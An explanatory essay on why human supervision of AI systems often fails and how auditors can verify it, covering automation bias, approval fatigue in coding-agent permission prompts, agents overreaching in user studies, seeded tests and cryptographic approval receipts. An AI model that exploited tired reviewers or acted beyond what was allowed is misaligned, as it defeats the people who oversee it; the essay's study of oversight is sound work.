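During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long watches missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem with a blank dial whose pointer moved one step a second. About a dozen times each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps and the observer had to press a key. He reported in 1948 that observers caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 74% in the second. The rate fell only slightly further over the rest of the two-hour watch.

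Psychologists call this fall in performance the vigilance decrement. Later reviews found it in many other tasks, with most of the decline in the first half-hour. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in a 2008 review that watching for rare events is hard and stressful work, even though it looks like doing nothing. If they are right, an employer can't solve the problem by hiring more motivated staff.

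Supervising an AI system is harder than watching Mackworth's dial in some ways and easier in others. A wrongly ranked job application may look just like a correctly ranked one, whereas a double jump always looked slightly different from a single one. Serious errors from a good system are also far less frequent than the double jumps, which came every two or three minutes, and people generally miss more when what they are looking for is rarer. But a supervisor may have an alarm, a second source of data or a colleague to ask, while Mackworth's observers had only the dial.

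### Believing the machine

A supervisor who stays alert may still trust the system too much. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on AI advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition of automation bias that includes omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. Suppose a caller to an emergency line describes a heart attack. A dispatcher who misses it because the system raised no alert makes an omission error. A dispatcher who hears the symptoms but leaves the call at the bottom of the queue, where the system put it, makes a commission error.

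Wang and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians to look for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans, with and without an AI system's diagnosis. The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the mistakes the clinicians made with the AI's help to automation bias, which affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

Per 200 scans, the average clinician made about 26 mistakes alone and about seven with the AI. Automation bias accounted for about three of those seven, so the 45.5% is less alarming than it sounds. A patient would be much better off with the biased clinician and the AI than with the unaided clinician. But a legislator who wants to require a clinician needs to know how much the clinician improves on the AI alone, which this comparison doesn't measure. A clinician who mostly follows the AI may add very little.

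*Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the output influenced the quality of their decisions. This suggests that a deployer who leaves no time for verification will get worse decisions.

### Catching an agent's mistakes

The clinicians had only the scans to think about, but someone using an AI agent usually has other work to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether its steps are safe and anticipating their possible consequences. In practice, users repeatedly approve prompts to keep the agent going and eventually stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

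Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how well people supervise an AI system continuously. Claude Code lets Claude write and run code on the user's computer, and in manual mode it asks permission before acting. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

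Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A developer would probably look harder at a command that could delete her own files. The decline over a session is also less certain because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison is therefore between different people, and those who clicked through prompts fastest may have been the most likely to reach fifty. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

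People did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people each reviewed an agent's actions one at a time, including the same seven in which the agent overreached. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) and stopped the rest. They probably did better partly because each person saw seven bad actions, not one as in the larger experiment, although the tasks and dangers also differed.

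The same experiment tested an alternative to constant approval, in which users wrote rules beforehand about what the agent could do. In the first sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action. Only 16 people wrote rules, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points. The result casts doubt on whether limits set in advance can replace a supervisor who is too slow. However, it may mainly reflect who wrote the limits, since an engineer who caps an agent's payments per hour has more time and knowledge than a volunteer writing rules for a study.

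Better displays have been disappointing as well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve, so asking supervisors whether a new display helps may not reveal whether it makes them more accurate.

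### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a careful reviewer might also approve nearly all of them. It is more worrying when considered alongside the experiment and the fact that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task. Plans are worth reading because they concern what the user wants and appear less often than permission prompts. But many users who reject a plan may just prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous errors.

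Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

People seem to move away from approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% by the 750th session. Over the same period, users went from interrupting Claude in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping) to about 9%. Anthropic interprets both trends as a change of strategy, from approving each action to monitoring Claude and intervening when needed.

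That may be partly true, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Users who approve everything automatically probably have longer turns, so they could interrupt more often per turn without interrupting more often per hour. The most common reason for interrupting was to give Claude missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). These users evidently look at the screen some of the time, but a supervisor on the loop has to be looking when the dangerous action happens. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted over 45 minutes, and Mackworth's observers were already missing about a quarter of the jumps after watching for that long.

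Human involvement was also lower in complex tasks, where mistakes would be harder to spot. Among agents that other companies built on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but 67% in highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude made the classifications behind these figures, and people may have reviewed some of the work later without Anthropic being able to see it.

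On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The company's own data make the decision defensible, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If a deployer's contract requires a human to approve each action and nobody has set a different default, this product update could put the deployer in breach. An administrator can prevent this by locking the manual setting for the whole organisation, but has to know that the default has changed.

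### A company that doubled its output

The best field evidence on rising volume comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer completed with AI. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer proposes to make to the shared code, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

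The company came close to its goal in the tenth month, when it was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Pull request volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end.

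The share of reviews with comments fell from 39% to 21%, but because volume tripled, the number of commented reviews rose by roughly two-thirds. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Each person seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the company's code output grew faster than its staff.

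The effect on code quality is harder to interpret. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. In ordinary business software with automated reviewers, much of the lost human review may never have caught anything. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain, and they claim only that quality did not suddenly drop. The company also had favourable conditions, including unlimited AI tools and many new code repositories. Its productivity target counted completed pull requests, so managers who looked only at that number would have seen the gain but not the loss of human review.

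Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations involved in AI. Humans reviewed pull requests with traces of AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that it comes from a small number of very productive people. For contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from an already low level of about 50% before agents arrived to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when a person wrote a pull request with AI, projects usually closed it without any explicit review. Contributions from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

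### How long a reviewer has

A person who must approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each if they take no breaks. The table shows how the time per decision changes with volume, and how many decisions the reviewer could check properly if each proper check took three minutes.

| Decisions per shift | Seconds for each | Share one person can check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 288 | All |
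| 200 | 144 | 80% |
| 400 | 72 | 40% |
| 800 | 36 | 20% |
| 1,600 | 18 | 10% |

A reviewer with 400 decisions to check can skim them all, or check 160 properly and leave the other 240. Suppose that eight of the 400 are wrong, that skimming catches 15% of errors and that a proper check catches 60%. Skimming everything would catch 1.2 errors on average. A random 160 cases would contain 3.2 errors on average, of which the reviewer would catch 1.9. In this invented example, checking fewer cases properly catches more errors, and would catch even more if the reviewer could pick the riskiest cases. But a law that requires a human to approve every decision forbids leaving cases unreviewed, which pushes the reviewer towards skimming.

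*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each request tires the reviewer a little and makes automatic approval more likely. In this model, a system that refers five hundred actions a day to its reviewer can be less safe than one that refers five. The results come from simulations on scored actions, not tests with people, so the best number of referrals depends on the assumed rate at which reviewers tire. It is still plausible that referring too many actions makes a system less safe.

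In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on the AI's known weaknesses or on borderline grades. The workshops were small and collected people's experiences, so they can't show which approach catches the most errors.

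### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Some critics think requiring human oversight is a mistake. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do what most of them require. He also argued that when a policy relies on a human to catch errors, an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm more easily, and the agency and vendor can blame the human when the algorithm fails. The policy then makes the system look legitimate without correcting its flaws. Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

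In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise policymakers who see a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to make up for it. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that the combination will have the strengths of both, when it also creates problems of its own. They recommend deciding what the human is for and regulating the whole system accordingly, and they list nine possible roles, including correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected, bearing responsibility and slowing things down. They disagree among themselves about how useful humans are, and take no position on which decisions machines should make.

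Different supervisory roles need different people and conditions. Someone who is there to correct errors needs time and independent information. A caseworker who is there to treat a benefits claimant with respect may succeed by listening, even if she never changes an outcome. Someone who is there to slow the process down may succeed without noticing anything. If a law requires only "human oversight", a regulator can't tell which kind of success to measure.

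The evidence supports Green's second claim better than his first. In line with the second, the operator in Uber's test car and the doctors in Utah's prescription trial both made a system acceptable to the state. His first claim, that people can't supervise these systems, is too broad. Uber's operator was looking down before the crash, but the Utah doctors had the training to see when a renewal needed more information, so people can evidently do some of this supervision.

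Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways oversight can reduce harm, ranked from least to most demanding: handover, in which a human takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits; error detection; and a combination of human and AI that performs better than either alone. A German robotaxi that asks its technical supervisor for approval needs only handover. Uber needed error detection from someone repeating a familiar route, in conditions close to those of Mackworth's experiment. A supervision requirement is therefore more likely to work if the system can detect when it needs help, though the errors that matter most may be ones it doesn't detect.

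Crootof and colleagues' argument is compatible with Green's but fits these cases better. Crootof and colleagues cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples of successful regulation of humans and machines together. The operators asleep at Peach Bottom show that reactor rules can fail too, but a reactor operator has a licence, a defined job and a control room built for that job, while a developer clicking through permission prompts has none of these.

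### What might help

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* mapped review articles on the subject and found that they generally presented remedies as advice or design principles, without evaluating whether the remedies worked. Some individual experiments have done so. One tested remedy is the cognitive forcing function, which makes a person think before accepting the machine's answer, for instance by asking for their own answer first.

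One way to give supervisors an active task is to have them record their own judgment before they see the AI's. A doctor who has to write down a diagnosis first can't simply agree with the AI, and the doctor and the hospital can examine the cases where the two disagree. This takes nearly as long as doing the work without the AI, so it suits ten difficult scans better than 400 routine ones. Another option is to plant errors so that supervisors encounter them more often, which also helps an outsider measure how well an individual supervisor catches errors.

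Shorter watches are the measure with the oldest evidence. Mackworth found that observers who alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour off kept close to their initial performance. Copying this schedule would require two people for every post and 48 handovers a day instead of three. If 1% of handovers each left the system unwatched for half an hour, it would go unwatched for about 88 hours a year instead of 5.5. Handovers between two people in the same room would probably fail much less often than that, so how well this measure works depends on where the supervisors sit.

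Giving each person fewer systems or decisions to supervise is the simplest measure, and the one deployers have the most reason to resist. Moving from 400 decisions a shift to 200 doubles the time for each, but it also doubles the wage bill unless the deployer accepts less output. It may not help someone who watches a single screen where little happens, because she already has plenty of time and very little to find. He and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for how much human review happens and how thorough it is, alongside their output targets, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a human. The company they studied had set a numerical output target with a deadline, but the share of code that people reviewed fell by 21 percentage points.

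## How can an outsider check that supervision took place?

Even if a deployer gives its supervisors short shifts and plenty of time, an inspector who arrives six months later sees only the evidence that someone kept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test compliance with the EU AI Act's oversight rules. An auditor can use a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether the overseer knows about automation bias. Alternatively, researchers can run a study that measures how many bad outputs overseers detect and correctly override while monitoring the system for a set time.

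The checklist takes little effort, but a supervisor who approves everything could satisfy every item on it. Adding items, such as the supervisor's skills or the maximum length of a shift, doesn't solve this, and there is no obvious place to stop. The study tests whether the supervision works, but it needs people trained in psychology or a similar field, and its results may not apply in other settings. The deployer might also have to repeat it whenever the software or the staff changes.

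Neither method has an agreed pass mark. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a deployer can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible. A European standard on human oversight is in preparation. Its requirements and guidance will not be specific to any sector, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, so it may be too general to set a pass mark for an emergency call centre, for example.

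Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running a study when the checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but a deployer with perfect paperwork and an inattentive supervisor would pass the checklist and would not be studied. Some studies should therefore be done at random.

### Rosters, logs and timings

Most auditors will start with the deployer's existing records. A roster shows who was supposed to be on watch. A relief record signed by both supervisors is better, because an auditor can compare the times to find gaps, and a false entry requires both people to cooperate. But staff can fill in a week of entries at once, so the auditor should compare them with something the supervisors don't control, such as door records or payroll. These might show, for example, that someone listed as on watch was on holiday. Even an accurate roster would not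 have revealed that the operators at Peach Bottom were asleep.

System logs are harder to invent because software writes them as events happen. They can show which account approved a decision and when, though a colleague may have borrowed the login, and the deployer can often edit the database. Abak (2026), in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, points out that a record of a stop order does not establish that the system received or applied it, and that a missing acknowledgement does not prove the order failed to arrive. An auditor who wants to know whether a pilot could have stopped a drone needs the drone's log as well as the console's, or can test this by asking the pilot to stop one.

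The time spent on each decision is good evidence of careless review, but it can't reliably show that a review was careful. If a loan file takes two minutes to read and the reviewer approved it four seconds after opening it, she almost certainly didn't read it. If she took ten minutes, she may have studied it or been doing something else. The spread of times is more useful than the average. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on most files and six minutes on a few is probably picking out the difficult ones, whereas one who spends 20 seconds on every file, however complicated, probably isn't. A deployer can undermine this evidence by disabling the "approve" button for the first minute, which makes the timings look plausible whether or not anyone reads the file.

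Attention sensors can add evidence from quiet hours, when even a careful supervisor has no reason to intervene. Like driver cameras in cars, they can show where a person is looking but not whether she is thinking about what she sees.

### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of the system's decisions that the supervisor changes, is easy to calculate, but regulators may be too quick to treat a very low rate as a sign of nominal review. Suppose two banks each process 10,000 loan applications and, for simplicity, that neither bank's reviewer ever overturns a correct decision.

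| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the system | 10 | 500 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 2% |
| Overrides | 9 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions that go through | 1 | 490 |

The override rate is about 0.1% at both banks, although one has an excellent system and an excellent reviewer and the other is wrongly deciding hundreds of loans. To tell them apart, the auditor has to find out how often the system is wrong. An independent expert could re-decide 200 randomly chosen approved cases, and would find about ten errors at the second bank and probably none at the first. Finding no errors is reassuring about the first bank's decisions but reveals little about its reviewer, since a good enough system would produce the same result without one.

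A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. If overrides fall by half over six months while the software and the mix of cases stay the same, the reviewer may be tiring of the job. But regulators shouldn't turn the rate into a target, because a reviewer who has to reject 3% of cases can pick them at random.

### Surprise tests at airports

An unannounced inspector can see whether anyone is at the post and ask that person to bring up live data. This is hard to fake at a few minutes' notice, but people behave differently when an inspector is in the room. A covert test avoids this problem by presenting the supervisor with a violation that looks real.

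Airports have the most published experience with covert tests. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons or fake explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 trials, Fortune (2015) reported. In one trial, the tester set off a metal detector, but the officers who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back. According to Zenko's *How Not to Red Team*, the testers had no specialised background or training.

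The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, had been running its own covert tests with better results. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, the TSA concluded in 2015 that the pass rates from one of its two testing programmes were unreliable and probably too high. Screeners at forty airports did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local staff did. Zenko quotes officials who struggled to find testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. In separate testimony, GAO reported that some airports had not submitted required data on how well screeners identified prohibited items between 2009 and 2014.

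An AI deployer that tests its own supervisors should expect the same inflation. Its tests are easier to disguise in some ways, because a planted loan application doesn't involve a tester whom reviewers might recognize, but reviewers will soon learn to spot test cases if they all arrive on Monday morning or share a fictional postcode. Even a good test is useless if nobody acts on the results. The TSA's headquarters did not require airports to follow the recommendations from its covert tests, or track whether they did.

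### Planting errors in the ordinary work

Airports run seeded tests all day using threat image projection. The software occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passing bag. When screeners see something suspicious, they press a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added the item. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image, in case it hid a real threat.

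In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these false images, which a European airport had shown to 728 screeners over four years. The software added a false image to 2.9% of bags. The researchers also had results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more false images were also more likely to catch the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item.

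This is encouraging because it shows that a cheap automatic test can predict performance on a more realistic one. But the result comes from a single airport, and the scores can't be taken at face value. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests but a higher share of the false images, averaging around 90% in the later years. Some false images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise those they have seen before. Buser and colleagues therefore advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from mediocre ones.

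Seeding also changes the behavior it measures. False images make threats less rare, so screeners may be more alert with the test running than they would be without it. This benefits the employer, but it means the auditor's result applies only as long as the seeding continues. Seeding can also make screeners less careful, because a screener who sees threats only in tests may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no false image. Buser and colleagues recommend keeping covert tests partly for this reason.

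The same data can show when attention fails. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more false images after ten minutes, and then got worse at an increasing rate. An employer with this data on its own staff could use it to decide how long a watch should last.

The test has to count false alarms as well. A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the auditor should also plant some unusual but correct cases and check whether the reviewer approves them. The airport's system could not measure false alarms properly, because many of the bags that screeners rejected broke some other rule, such as the limit on liquids.

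The method is fairly easy to copy for AI supervision where a human approves each action. The software can replace a genuine request with a dangerous one, as Anthropic did in its experiment with coding tools, and discard the dangerous request whatever the reviewer answers. The method is harder to copy where the supervisor watches a system that acts by itself. Flying a real drone towards a crane to test whether the pilot notices would be dangerous, so the deployer would have to display a simulated fault on the pilot's screen while the drone flew safely. The simulated fault could distract the pilot from a real one at the same moment. The airport avoids this problem by stopping the belt for a second look.

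### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a supervisor catches at least 90% of errors. One test is to plant 29 errors and see whether she catches them all. If her true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of this would be 0.9^29, or about 4.7%, and it would be smaller if her rate were lower. Catching all 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that her rate is at least 90%. A test with 28 errors would be slightly too short, because the chance would be 5.2%, which is above the 5% limit.

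An auditor who relied on the system's natural errors would need far more cases. If the system makes one error in every 1,000 decisions, it would take about 29,000 decisions to produce 29 errors. A reviewer who handles 400 a day would need 73 working days. The auditor would also have to find out which of the 29,000 decisions were wrong, including those the reviewer missed, and might have to redo all the work to do so. If the deployer instead planted errors in 2% of cases, the reviewer would see eight a day, and the test would take four days.

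| Share of errors the supervisor should catch | Planted errors needed, with none missed | Ordinary cases needed at one error per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 5,000 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 14,000 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 29,000 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 59,000 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 299,000 |

Good supervisors will often fail a test that allows no misses. A supervisor who catches 95% of errors exceeds the required 90%, but has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Even one who catches 99% would fail about a quarter of the time. The regulator can make the test fairer by planting more errors and allowing some misses. With 61 planted errors and two misses allowed, a pass gives the same confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, and the supervisor who catches 95% passes about 41% of the time.

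Comparing individuals takes more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences rather than luck. About 100 false images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. In the last six months of the data, when most screeners were scoring well, reaching 0.8 would have taken 324 images per screener, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer.

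All these calculations assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If the deployer plants loan applications with an extra zero in the salary, but the system's real mistakes involve misread employment histories, 29 catches out of 29 show only that the supervisor can spot extra zeros. The planted errors also need to be spread over different days and hours, because a supervisor who catches all 29 on a Tuesday morning may miss most of them at four on a Sunday morning.

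### What a signature proves

Several people have proposed making approvals harder to fake by having the supervisor sign each one cryptographically. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, describes such a scheme. Suppose an AI agent wants to send $2.4 million to a supplier:

1. The software computes a fingerprint of the exact payment, which would change if anyone altered the amount or the account.
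2. The approver signs that fingerprint with a key held on her own device, which she unlocks with a PIN or biometric check.
3. In the strictest version, the payment system checks the signature before it sends the money, and accepts each approval only once.

The agent can't approve its own request, and a company can require two approvers. An auditor could verify the receipt years later without trusting the company's database, which makes it much better evidence than a log entry that reads "approved by manager".

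The scheme is an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It has no official status, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The August 2026 version expires in February 2027. Schrock's company, EMILIA Protocol, has the same name as the scheme and an obvious interest in its success.

A valid receipt shows that a particular key approved a particular action. Whoever keeps the directory of approvers links that key to a person, so a company that controls its own directory could register a key in an employee's name and sign with it. Schrock acknowledges this, and also says that a receipt doesn't prove the approver understood what she approved. She may not have read the request, or her screen may have displayed a different payment from the one she signed. For large payments, the draft requires the amount and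 recipient to appear on a second screen that the company running the approval software doesn't control.

An approver who is shown the right payment may still sign without reading it. Schrock's draft recommends familiar measures against this: monitoring how quickly people sign, tracking how often they refuse, and running drills, with their consent, in which the display doesn't match the request. These drills are seeded tests, so even a cryptographic scheme needs seeded tests to check whether approvers are paying attention. To limit approval fatigue, the draft also recommends that companies reserve signatures for rare, high-risk actions.

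Another individual draft tries to record what the reviewer did. Andreas Ehstand, an independent researcher, submitted it to the IETF in September 2026. He describes it as a work in progress that the IETF has neither adopted as a standard nor endorsed. He explains in *Options for Verifying AI-Drafted Defense Acquisition Documents* (Divergent Options, 2026) how the draft could apply to military purchasing. In his invented example, a contract allows delivery dates to change only with the buyer's written approval, but an AI summary says that they "may be adjusted". The reviewer signs the summary, and when the delivery is late, nobody can show whether a human compared the summary with the contract.

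Ehstand's record would list which version the reviewer saw, what she checked against which source, what she decided and from which alternatives, and who released the document on what authority. If she checked nothing, it would be marked "observed only". That label gives an honest reviewer something truthful to write when she had no time to check, and lets an auditor count how often that happens. The label will work only if managers don't punish people for using it. Ehstand accepts that reviewers might mark everything as checked by default, and that the record alone would not establish that any check took place. A false claim would still be easier to expose than with a bare "reviewed", because an auditor could repeat the specific comparison the reviewer recorded.

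*Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records* (Schrock, 2026) lists eleven proposed formats and related projects for recording what AI agents do. They leave room to record a human's approval but don't define what counts as approval. Under the draft, a field that merely asserts that a human approved would not count as evidence.

Signatures suit approvals better than continuous supervision, because a supervisor who watches a drone for an hour in which nothing happens has nothing to sign. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *Agent Auditing Architecture*, propose that audit records treat an agent's authorisation as changing over time. Such records could help an auditor find an agent that kept working after its authorisation ended, but not an authorised agent that nobody was supervising.

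### Privacy, secrecy and who pays the auditor

Records that show supervision took place also reveal information about the employee who did it. A log of every decision shows how fast she works and when she takes breaks, and a camera shows much more. According to Langer and colleagues, the AI Act prohibits some systems that infer emotions but allows systems to infer physical states such as fatigue. They ask what happens when the fatigue is a symptom of depression. A company that installed a camera to check that supervisors are awake could collect medical information about them.

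To judge a deployer, auditors often need only the detection rate of the whole team, not each person's score. Schrock's second draft lets a record carry only the fingerprint of an approval, so the approver's name stays hidden until someone with a reason to know asks for it. Until then, the approval doesn't count as evidence. Individual scores are most dangerous when they affect pay, as they do at some airports, because a short test would partly reward luck. An employer should look at the workload before blaming anyone for a low score.

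Secrecy is a harder problem, because the organisations with the most dangerous systems have the best reasons to hide their test results. When the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) tested airport checkpoints again, it found weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures but published no details. The public learned of a failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80% only because an unnamed source told ABC News, according to Fortune (2017). GAO's *Aviation Security*, the public version of a classified report from January 2019, also leaves out the results of the TSA's covert tests. Publishing the results might help a terrorist, but without them passengers can't tell whether screening has improved since 2015.

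Militaries will be at least as secretive about their AI, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. As a compromise, inspectors with security clearance could plant errors for supervisors to catch and publish only whether each unit met the standard. An enemy would learn little from that, although a unit that failed might persuade its superiors to classify the result.

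The last difficulty is that the deployer usually chooses and pays the auditor. A company that needs a certificate to keep its system running wants a pass, and can hire a more lenient firm next year if it doesn't get one. The TSA did hire a contractor whose tests made its screeners look worse, but it already suspected that its own figures were wrong and wanted to know. Statutory audit schemes can restrict a company's choice of auditor. Seeded tests are a cheaper protection. A regulator could write the planted errors itself and keep the answers, so even an auditor who wanted to please the client would have to send in the supervisor's responses for someone else to mark.

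## What have courts and regulators done about nominal human review?

People who have challenged nominal review in court have relied on refusal letters, the other side's documents and sometimes a figure for how fast the other side made decisions, rather than on seeded tests. Courts have still been willing to examine what actually determined a decision that a human had nominally reviewed. So far, however, claimants have won information and money but not better supervision.

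### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

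That last point mattered because, if the lender's refusal was the only decision, a loan officer's involvement might have kept the whole process outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only solely automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The EU court held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays such a determining role. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work. The scoring agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

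This approach avoids the difficult question of what the loan officer did. OQ did not have to show how long anyone had looked at her file, only that refusals nearly always followed low scores. But a careful lender might also refuse almost everyone with a low score because the scores are good, so the ruling is not a finding that the lender's review was nominal. The ruling also concerned a score that one company passes to another, so a bank that calculates its own scores and has an employee confirm the result could argue that its case is different. Hamburg's data protection authority nevertheless saw wider implications in the ruling on the day it was issued, comparing credit agencies to AI systems that do preparatory work for a decision, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

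OQ had complained to her regional data protection authority in October 2018, and the authority had sided with SCHUFA. Five years later, her case went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, the National Law Review reported. By then SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score. The EU Court of Justice's ruling probably helped later applicants more than it helped her, particularly because the court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

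In February 2025, the same court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The company must explain how it used her data to reach the result, and a mathematical formula is not enough. If it claims a trade secret, a court or authority decides what she may see. Later that year, the Hamburg authority fined a financial company nearly €500,000 for failing to properly explain automated credit card refusals. An explanation may be an applicant's only way to discover that a person barely reviewed the decision, though neither case tested the quality of human review.

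### Uber's symbolic reviewers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did assess the human step in a case against Uber, which had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. When the drivers asked why, Uber replied that human teams had reviewed the decisions, according to Personnel Today. In April 2023, the court overturned a lower court on this point, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted by Fountain Court, 2023, the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers). WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the case also notes a lack of personal contact. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, despite the human reviews.

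The court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding information the drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had to disclose the factors it had considered and roughly how much each counted. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers and ordered it to pay €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by ADCU, the drivers' union. The money went to the drivers, and each further day of delay cost Uber another €4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). At that rate, the penalty represents 146 days of non-compliance.

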